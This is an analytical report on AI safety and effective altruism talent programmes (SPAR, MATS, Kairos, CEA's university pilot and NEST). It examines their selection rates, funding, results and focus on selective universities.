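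Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford jointly started SPAR, which matched students around the world with research advisers. The programme is remote and part-time. In spring 2025 participants volunteered five to 20 hours a week for three months, and mentors gave two to ten hours a week. A year later SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, among others.

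Each mentor chooses from the applicants to their own project. In autumn 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Among people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 20% for three to five projects and 33% for six to ten. If each decision were independent, the chance per application would be about 9% for the first group and 5% for the other two. Applying widely still more than doubled a person's overall chance, which favours people who have the time and know how the system works.

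Competition has since increased, with applications more than doubling in six months of 2026. Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the additional applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones also grew. Kairos had kept the cost of each extra participant low, partly by limiting spending on computing. It now plans to spend more and to hire research managers to help less experienced mentors.

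MATS, which began in connection with Stanford's existential risk initiative, is a full-time fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. It offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, free housing and food, and travel if needed. The stipend and computing alone come to about 80 times what BlueDot spent on each student in 2022, and would total $5.2 million for the 120 fellows mentioned in MATS's *Summer 2026*.

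About 2,200 people applied for that summer's places. A language model first screened out those who clearly fell short, then graded the rest. For technical applicants, MATS combined the grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It multiplied the research grade by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant graded 80 on everything would score 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. About 600 people reached the last stage, in which mentors ranked the people who had applied to work with them. About 120 received offers.

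MATS (2026) compared several years of applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on a timed coding test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. But the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. This is partly to be expected, because the fellows had all passed a demanding selection and differed less than the applicants had. Still, the finding held for three cohorts, and MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. In the best year, everything in the applications together explained about a third of the variation in mentors' ratings.

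MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. But it expects applicants to already understand the risks from AI and be committed to reducing them, and many would probably have looked for such jobs without the programme. BlueDot's figure of 36% is for people at a much earlier stage, so comparing the two does not show which programme made more difference.

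The share of applicants who got a place fell steeply as the programmes became more advanced and better known:

| Programme | Applied | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge's course, summer 2021 | About 260 | 168 | About 65% |
| AI alignment course, 2022 | 450 | 342 | 76% |
| SPAR, latest round in 2026 | 6,000 | Over 500 expected | About 8% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 | About 5% |

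Anyone may apply to MATS, but it turns away about as large a share of applicants as the most selective American universities do.

### Short workshops

The Global Challenges Project started by helping student groups, including some at CEA's focus universities. It now runs workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. Kairos took it over in early 2026 and expected to hold six workshops between June and November, each for about 30 people.

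Kairos considers short, in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to start working on it full-time. A course can explain the field, but it does not usually let people meet possible employers and others who are about to leave their jobs in person. Kairos published no figures to support its view. People who travel to a workshop about changing careers are likely to be close to deciding already, so a high rate of career changes afterwards would not show that the workshop caused them.

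The Columbia organizer's criticism of retreats applies less to someone who has already taken a ten-week course than to a student three months after a first meeting. It may apply more to events for people entirely new to the subject. One such event, in August 2026, was meant to bring 40 of the world's best competitive debaters to Berkeley for a weekend of talks, in the hope of convincing them that AI safety mattered.

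Other workshops now look for people well beyond university age. The Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event for experienced professionals in September 2026, received over 700 applications. Jacob told rejected applicants in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the organizers had expanded the event but still turned most people down. They wanted backgrounds in management, government, law, finance and cybersecurity, which undergraduates rarely have.

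### What the programmes publish about universities

These programmes' reports do not list participants' universities, so they cannot show whether open applications reduced the share of participants from selective universities. BlueDot has published participants' career stages and some data on their countries, SPAR has published the number of countries, and MATS has published participants' levels of education. The programmes probably have data on universities, since BlueDot and MATS both ask about applicants' backgrounds.

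SPAR is more international than the campus programmes. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants in 55 countries, while Pathfinder had 65 organizers in 11. But a larger programme would reach more countries anyway, and 200 of the 309 participants could have been at American universities without changing the country count. Participants' countries also don't show how selective their universities are, since a student in Singapore or Switzerland may attend one as selective as Harvard.

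BlueDot's data suggest that when a course is open to the whole world, participants from richer countries are more likely to do well. In Jones's analysis, 94% of the strongest participants came from countries with an average income per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the other participants. Jones thought education, free time and internet connections might all play a part. Jones decided not to use country in selection, partly because it seemed unfair.

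According to the same analysis, about 60% of the people BlueDot accepted had come on someone's recommendation. The EA community accounted for 20% of all those accepted, and 80,000 Hours for another 15%. BlueDot accepted 58% of applicants who came through 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, but only 14% of those from its LinkedIn advertisements. It did not use the source of an application in its decisions. It thought applicants from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong were more likely to share its view of AI safety and to have thought about their careers. Even so, 80,000 Hours had spent years recruiting at top universities, so an open application form could easily bring in many of the same people.

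MATS similarly found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization was more closely associated with selection than any other kind of reference. Students at Berkeley or Harvard can meet such people at a campus dinner, while those elsewhere may first have to get into SPAR.

A wide pool of applicants can still produce a narrow set of participants. Suppose a programme has 1,000 applicants, 10% of them from selective universities, and admits 20% of that group and 5% of everyone else. It would admit 20 people from selective universities and 45 from elsewhere, so 10% of the applicants would fill 31% of the places.

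Applicants' levels of education can't replace this information. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified and that the share with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35% over five cohorts. The share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts, then dropped to 8% in the last. The percentages for the last cohort add up to only 75%, which suggests that education data is missing for about a quarter of those applicants.

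### The shortage of generalists

By 2026 someone who wanted to do research could move from BlueDot to SPAR to MATS and then to a junior job. In April Kairos and Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, argued that nothing similar existed for "generalists", meaning people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, give out grants or start organizations. The usual route for generalists was to run a strong university group and hope to be noticed.

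They counted over 20 research fellowships, which would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven non-research fellowships, which would train around 300. Employers had told them that a research job often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research job attracted hundreds of applicants, of whom frequently no more than five met the basic requirements. Only five to ten people a year went from the existing programmes into jobs building up the field.

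The fellowship numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Kairos and Constellation also estimated that a few hundred people worked in non-research jobs and a few thousand in research. If "a few" means three in both cases, there was one trainee for each existing generalist and about three for every four researchers. By that measure, generalists were not short of training places. Reports that jobs were hard to fill are better evidence, although they rest on employers' impressions and come from an organization that was about to launch a programme for generalists.

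There are many competent managers outside the field, but Kairos and Constellation thought that someone choosing which projects to run needed to understand the field and care about its aims. They agreed that organizations could hire experienced accountants and lawyers who knew little about AI. The Lateral Workshop's 700 applications suggest that a fair number of experienced people would be willing to learn. If a few days or months of preparation are enough, the field could reduce its shortage of managers by introducing these people to organizations, without training many more graduates.

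Kairos and Constellation argued that generalists were harder to find than researchers, but did not argue that generalists did more good. They believed there were already more good ideas for policy and research than people able to carry them out, and that AI might take over research before other work.

The Generator Residency ran in Berkeley from mid-June to late August 2026 and paid $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first weeks writing proposals and meeting people, then carried out a project with a budget and advice from experienced staff at organizations such as METR. The project gives employers something to judge them by. The aim is for most residents who want jobs to have full-time ones within a year, so it is too early to know whether the residency worked.

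Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first group's projects. Two residents organized the Lateral Workshop, and others became chiefs of staff, trained new managers or built software to match people with jobs. MATS and SPAR have also added places for generalists.

Several residents went back to working on campus groups. One was co-president of Stanford's AI safety group, and another was organizing MIT's. Vy Tran was planning a Kairos programme to place experienced organizers full-time with university groups that had "high unrealized potential" but too few people to run them. CEA had tried much the same with its Campus Specialists. Tran was asking organizers at several universities what they needed and looking for one or two places to start.

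## CEA and NEST return to selected universities, 2024 to 2026

CEA went back to a list of selective universities in July 2024, two years after it gave up the Campus Specialist programme. At first it gave extra help to EA groups at ten universities, and it kept a mentoring programme open to EA groups anywhere. In 2026 a new organization, NEST, drew up its own list.

### Mentoring for EA groups anywhere

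The Organizer Support Program is CEA's main service for university EA groups. In late 2023 CEA merged the University Group Accelerator Program into it, so new and established groups now apply to the same program. Organizers have a kick-off session and three one-hour calls with a mentor over three weeks, and can attend four workshops. Many keep talking to their mentor for the rest of the semester. According to CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, new organizers also get a sample plan for their first semester and training in how to run an introductory fellowship.

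In 2024, 189 organizers from 34 countries took part. Joris and colleagues gave these figures for the two rounds:

| Round | Organizers who applied | Organizers accepted | Groups accepted | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 123 | 98 | 63 | 26 |
| Autumn 2024 | 128 | 97 | 66 | 25 |

CEA accepted 78% of the applicants, so an organizer at an obscure university had a good chance of getting a mentor.

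When CEA merged the programmes, it stopped guaranteeing stipends to organizers of new groups because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere. It still pays for snacks, banners, books and other ordinary costs. Between August 2023 and June 2024 it gave 52 groups a total of $122,077, an average of about $2,350 each. The lowest American starting salary for a Campus Specialist was about 28 times the average grant.

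A commenter, Jason, asked how much CEA spent on university groups overall, partly so that readers could discuss its decision to favour "super-elite universities". Joris Pijpers, who led the team, replied that staff were the largest expense, followed by the grants. In December 2024 he said he still planned to provide more information. Without a total, outsiders can't calculate how much CEA spends for each highly engaged person it produces, either through its general support or at the universities it favours.

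Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications from EA groups for organizers' pay at the end of 2024, and CEA said it would explore paying part-time organizers itself. CEA's mentoring programme for autumn 2026 still offered no stipend.

### The pilot at ten universities

The pilot began with Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. All ten had been among the 17 focus universities of 2021. CEA defined "top universities" as places that consistently produce a high concentration of influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists, a definition close to its main criterion in 2021.

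Fifteen organizers joined in the first year. Their mentoring started in July, while other groups' started in late August, so they had more time to prepare before students arrived. In August, CEA held a retreat in Boston where organizers planned the semester, and their average motivation rose from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10. A November workshop covered what to offer students after the introductory fellowship, because CEA thought this period often determined whether students stayed involved.

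CEA wanted at least ten groups to be "operating at an exceptional level" by June 2027, as Stanford's group had in 2020 and Cambridge's in 2021. Each group was to meet the yearly targets of eight new highly engaged people, 50 fellowship completions and 15 to 20 conference attendees, and to have a written process for handing over to new leaders. In 2025–26, CEA wanted at least seven of the ten to have strong succession plans and know who their next organizers would be. This goal was meant to prevent the succession problem that had left Stanford's group nearly dormant in 2016.

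CEA's *Strategy Lead*, the advertisement for someone to lead the pilot, goes further, mentioning thriving groups at about 20 top universities by 2027. It offers an experienced American candidate a package of up to $128,143 a year.

CEA filled the job. Its staff profile *Kennan McClung* gives McClung's title as strategy lead for the pilot universities. He had expanded the university programme at One for the World and studied at Columbia. McClung later became CEA's groups lead while still running the pilot, according to CEA's staff page *Meet the team*, which dates from June 2026 or later. James Lester, who had helped organize EA and AI safety groups while studying at Cambridge and Oxford, was developing CEA's support for top universities. Pijpers had moved to another role at CEA.

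### Mentors in place of employees

The Campus Specialist programme had employed people to spend most of their week building a group. The pilot mainly helps students who run groups alongside their degrees. This is much cheaper, and CEA can try an idea without first spending six months hiring someone. But students have less time than a full-time specialist and usually leave after a few years.

The pilot's organizers could still apply to Open Philanthropy for pay until the end of 2024, so some may have been paid at first. CEA had also taken over funding two full-time EA university organizers that summer. It was not accepting applications from others, but as part of its work on the pilot, it was considering whether to fund more.

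CEA was also more careful about its workload than in 2021 and 2022, when it kept adding services for the focus universities until its team could no longer manage them. In December 2024 its Uni Groups Team, which then had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff, cancelled its winter retreat for organizers and its summer internship to concentrate on the Organizer Support Program and on hiring for the pilot.

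CEA acknowledged in a footnote to the pilot plan that organizers had sometimes been "too hyped/ overly zealous" but said it was now "pretty far from that world". It still wanted to encourage critical thinking and humility, and hoped that at least two groups would set an example for the others. It also told organizers not to pursue the numerical targets naively.

CEA may have been right that most groups in 2024 had too little enthusiasm, since several of the ten needed reviving. But Columbia was on the list, and the former president of its group had published his complaint about persuasion and retreats only 14 months earlier. Three of the four yearly targets also reward recruiting more people, and no comparable target measures whether members can explain the best objections to what they have learned. A footnote offers little protection if organizers feel they have to reach 50 completions.

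### The team lead's unease

Pijpers commented on the plan that most of the talented people effective altruism needed were not at these few institutions. He said that many people with the right talents and motives might never get to use them because of poverty, poor education or a lack of opportunities. He often felt sad that a small fraction of people had such outsized opportunities to shape the world.

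He still supported the pilot. People in certain positions do have far more power and money than others, and he thought CEA should try to interest them in using both to do good. He was also more comfortable spending extra time on a few groups now that CEA's support for the others was well established. And he expected the pilot to produce ideas that CEA could use everywhere.

Pijpers estimated that from May to October 2024 the team spent about 20% of its time on the pilot and at least 30% on its broader programmes. If the 20% went to ten groups and the 30% to the 66 in the autumn round, each pilot group received about four times as much time as each of the others. This is a clear preference, but a milder one than in 2021, when the groups team gave about half of its attention to the focus universities.

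His first reason, an argument for reaching influential people, depends on what those people later do with their influence. CEA's yearly targets for the pilot do not measure this. They count things any group could count, so a highly engaged future senator adds no more to the total than a highly engaged future schoolteacher. To find out whether these ten universities deserve extra help, CEA will have to follow members for many years after they graduate.

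### Results by early 2026

In February 2025, Pijpers, posting as Joris P, reported the first result. The pilot groups had received an average of 32 applications for their introductory fellowships in autumn 2024, up from 14 a year earlier, though some of the earlier data were missing. Two groups had received no applications in autumn 2023, so part of the increase came from restarting groups that had been doing very little.

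A year later, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, published totals for the pilot groups and for the other university groups that CEA supported:

| Measure | Pilot, 2024 | Pilot, 2025 | Other groups, 2024 | Other groups, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at introductory events | 205 | 638 | About 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| People completing an introductory fellowship | 113 | 235 | About 650 | About 700 |
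| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | About 200 | About 275 |

Completions at the pilot groups rose by 108% and the number of highly engaged members by 133%. CEA's table lists these increases as 209% and 233%, apparently because CEA divided the 2025 figures by the 2024 figures without subtracting 100%. At the other groups, completions rose by about 8% and the number of highly engaged members by about 38%, so a general recovery in student interest probably explains only part of the pilot's growth.

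The 2024 figures may be too low, however. The pilot began in July, and CEA did not say whether it had counted people from before then. If it counted only the autumn, the table compares one semester with two. Doubling the 113 completions would give 226, almost the same as the 235 for 2025. The records also seem incomplete. Ten groups received an average of 32 applications each in autumn 2024, or about 320 in total, yet CEA counted only 205 people at introductory events that year. The increase in applications from one autumn to the next is therefore better evidence of growth than the yearly totals.

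It is also unclear how close the groups are to their targets, because CEA added groups to its programmes in 2025 and did not say how many were in the pilot. The 2025 averages depend heavily on that number.

| Number of pilot groups | Completions per group | Highly engaged members per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 16 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Target for 2027 | 50 | 8 new ones |

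With only ten groups, the pilot may have reached its target for highly engaged people two years early, but the target is for new people each year, and the 84 may include some of the 36 from the year before. If all 36 were still members, only 48 were new, or about five per group. The pilot is further from its target for completions, since ten groups would need 500 a year, more than twice the total for 2025.

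Li and colleagues did not repeat the 2027 targets or withdraw them. CEA aimed to increase participation across its programmes by 10% to 15% in 2026, less than in 2025, so that it could prepare for faster growth from 2027. If the pilot groups grew by 15%, they would have about 270 completions in 2026. To reach 500 by summer 2027, they would have to grow much faster than the rest of CEA.

The figures also suggest that students at these ten universities were no easier to involve than students elsewhere. In 2025 the pilot groups had about 36 highly engaged members for every 100 people who completed a fellowship, and the other groups had about 39. The comparison is rough because members may have completed the fellowship in an earlier year and organizers may judge engagement differently. It also doesn't measure how much good each person will do, which was CEA's main reason for choosing the ten.

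CEA claimed one visible success, the revival of Stanford's EA group. Kuhan Jeyapragasan had already rebuilt that group once, before 2020.

### Community Building Grants move to EA Funds

In March 2026, while it was increasing its support for selected universities, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that it would give less support to professional city and national groups. EA Funds, which had joined CEA in July 2025, would take over evaluating Community Building Grants from the groups team. The groups team completed the 2026 evaluations early to avoid interrupting anyone's funding.

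There were 11 recipients that year, none of them a university group:

- **National groups:** Australia, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland
- **City groups:** New York and Washington
- **AI safety:** AI Safety India

Coefficient Giving still provides the money for these groups, and EA Funds will keep it separate from the EA Infrastructure Fund's own money. New groups cannot apply for these grants but can apply to the Infrastructure Fund. CEA ended its regular check-ins and its retreat for grant recipients, who took over the group calls and online chat.

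CEA wanted programmes it could repeat in many places, as it had with its regional conferences. It had considered writing a standard guide for city and national groups, but the best groups worked in very different ways and a group's success depended heavily on its leader. CEA had concluded that most of the benefit came from the money, although it published no figures to support this. It accepted that some recipients wanted more guidance, that recruiting and keeping good leaders might become harder, and that groups might have less chance to learn from one another.

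One commenter wondered whether CEA was undervaluing help that was hard to measure. The best leaders the commenter knew encouraged their members and held them to their commitments, even though this took time and did not scale. CEA's own view that a group depends heavily on its leader supports this concern, since it suggests that supporting the leader is worth a lot.

The pilot doesn't scale easily either, since it gives a few groups much more staff time than others get. CEA justified it by citing the students' talent and the chance to test ideas for other groups. The decision reverses one from 2022, when CEA closed its focus-university programme but kept supporting city and national groups, partly because it rated that support more highly. At the time, CEA judged EA Israel about as valuable as EA Oxford. By 2026, EA Israel no longer got help from the groups team, while Oxford was getting extra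 mentoring.

### NEST's list of universities

The Network for EA Support & Training (NEST) also gives a few universities close attention. Its founders are Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, and Sarah Bluhm, who worked on CEA's university groups team. By late May 2026, Bluhm was offering help from a NEST address in comments on *College students, you should run a virtual summer EA intro*, a post about online courses for students about to start university.

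Reardon was especially keen to hear from people at 13 places, taken from a longer list:

| Type | Places |
|---|---|
| Private, United States | Columbia, Cornell, Georgetown, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, New York University, Southern California, Stanford, the Claremont Colleges |
| Public, United States | Michigan, UCLA |
| Canada | Toronto |

He and Bluhm planned to concentrate on seven universities. They would coach organizers, visit campuses, help plan events and courses, and give each group up to $20,000 for expenses. They also wanted to hire full-time organizers, who might each cover one or two universities. Reardon thought that every university on the long list deserved at least one full-time person, but that few people had the judgement, energy and knowledge for the job. He believed that CEA would agree and that its team felt spread too thin.

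NEST has therefore revived the most expensive part of the Campus Specialist programme, the full-time organizer, but it has fewer universities to manage. Reardon and Bluhm also plan to visit the campuses. CEA had managed its specialists largely through remote calls, which it later found less helpful than it had hoped.

Columbia, Harvard, MIT and Stanford, four of the 13 places, were in CEA's pilot. The three groups that Reardon named as already thriving, at Chicago, Berkeley and Yale, were also in the pilot. His impressions suggest that the pilot's results varied a good deal between universities, although groups can thrive or struggle for reasons unrelated to CEA.

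Reardon chose universities for much the same reasons as CEA had in 2021, and added that students can easily meet one another. He would not put effort into other settings until he was confident that the university groups had thorough support.

A commenter asked whether this meant that most community builders should concentrate on North American universities, and if so, why Oxford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, the National University of Singapore and Melbourne, for example, should have lower priority. Reardon answered that the choice was mostly about him and Bluhm, who were American, and that it was good to focus. He had considered Europe early on but thought it was too far away, physically and culturally, for the close contact they had in mind.

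This is a better reason than believing that American students matter more, and it fits what CEA learned about managing people from a distance. It also means the list reflects where two founders happen to live. If new organizations keep starting in the United States and each makes the same reasonable choice, groups in other countries will keep getting less help, even if nobody thinks they deserve less.

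### Teaching ideas or steering careers

NEST calls its approach "ideas-first", in contrast to groups that mainly recruit people for particular organizations or fields. It wants members to understand about 200 concepts from subjects such as economics, philosophy and statistics, and to form their own views about which problems matter most. It also wants groups to invite people with other ideas about doing good and give them a full hearing. Some members will probably go on to important jobs, but NEST does not choose its activities to maximize how many do.

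Reardon's *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* (2026) gives two main arguments for this. The first is that the world is still short of good ideas, and helping able people to think for themselves might produce more of them, while filling existing jobs will not. The second is that if effective altruists hide their moral reasons and present their work as a technical career in AI safety, they will attract people who never learn those reasons and cannot pass them on. The altruism that guided the original members' choices will then disappear once those members retire or burn out.

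This is almost the opposite of Claire Zabel's argument in 2022. She thought that people could help to prevent an AI catastrophe without accepting much philosophy, and that requiring it would turn many of them away. Both can be right because their aims differ. Zabel's approach is the better choice for someone who mainly wants more AI safety researchers within a few years, but there is more reason to support Reardon's if you worry that the most important problem may turn out to be something else, since people trained for one field may not notice when another becomes more urgent.

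Reardon accepts that his approach will reach few students. He would consider it a "wild" success if 2% of a campus engaged meaningfully with a group. He guesses that every campus on his list has at least 20 people who already know about and sympathize with effective altruism, and three to ten times as many who enjoy big questions. If a campus has exactly 20 sympathizers, the two groups total 80 to 220 people. On a campus of 7,000 students, 2% is 140, so a group would need to reach a large share of the people it could hope to interest.

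To find them, he suggests cheap and slightly silly events. At a stall, for example, an organizer might donate 20 cents to a student's chosen charity for each push-up the student does, then ask about the choice. Groups could also hold meetups for fans of popular science channels, or talks with titles such as "Should Vegans Eat Beef?" An organizer would then talk one-to-one with students who enjoy these events, listen to their views and recommend something to read. *Pluralistic EA stewardship* similarly advises organizers to look for people who already find these values appealing instead of trying to persuade those who do not.

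Like NEST, CEA wants groups that are not committed to one cause, and it had moved its support for AI safety groups into Kairos partly for that reason. The practical difference is that CEA has a yearly target for members who act on the ideas, often by choosing a career, while NEST asks whether people understand the ideas and have others who will help them act. An organizer without a career target has less reason to push an undecided student towards AI, and that pressure was the main complaint from Columbia.

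Reardon wants groups to be "fun and well-funded", with good food and pleasant rooms, because they compete for students with consulting firms that hold cocktail parties. A $20,000 budget is nearly three times what Open Philanthropy called typical for an American group in 2023. NEST's spending could also bring back a problem that George Rosenfeld raised in 2022, when he worried that spending like this made students suspicious or gave them a reason to agree with whoever was paying. NEST could check for this by asking members to explain some of its 200 concepts, and the best objections to them, at the start and end of a year.
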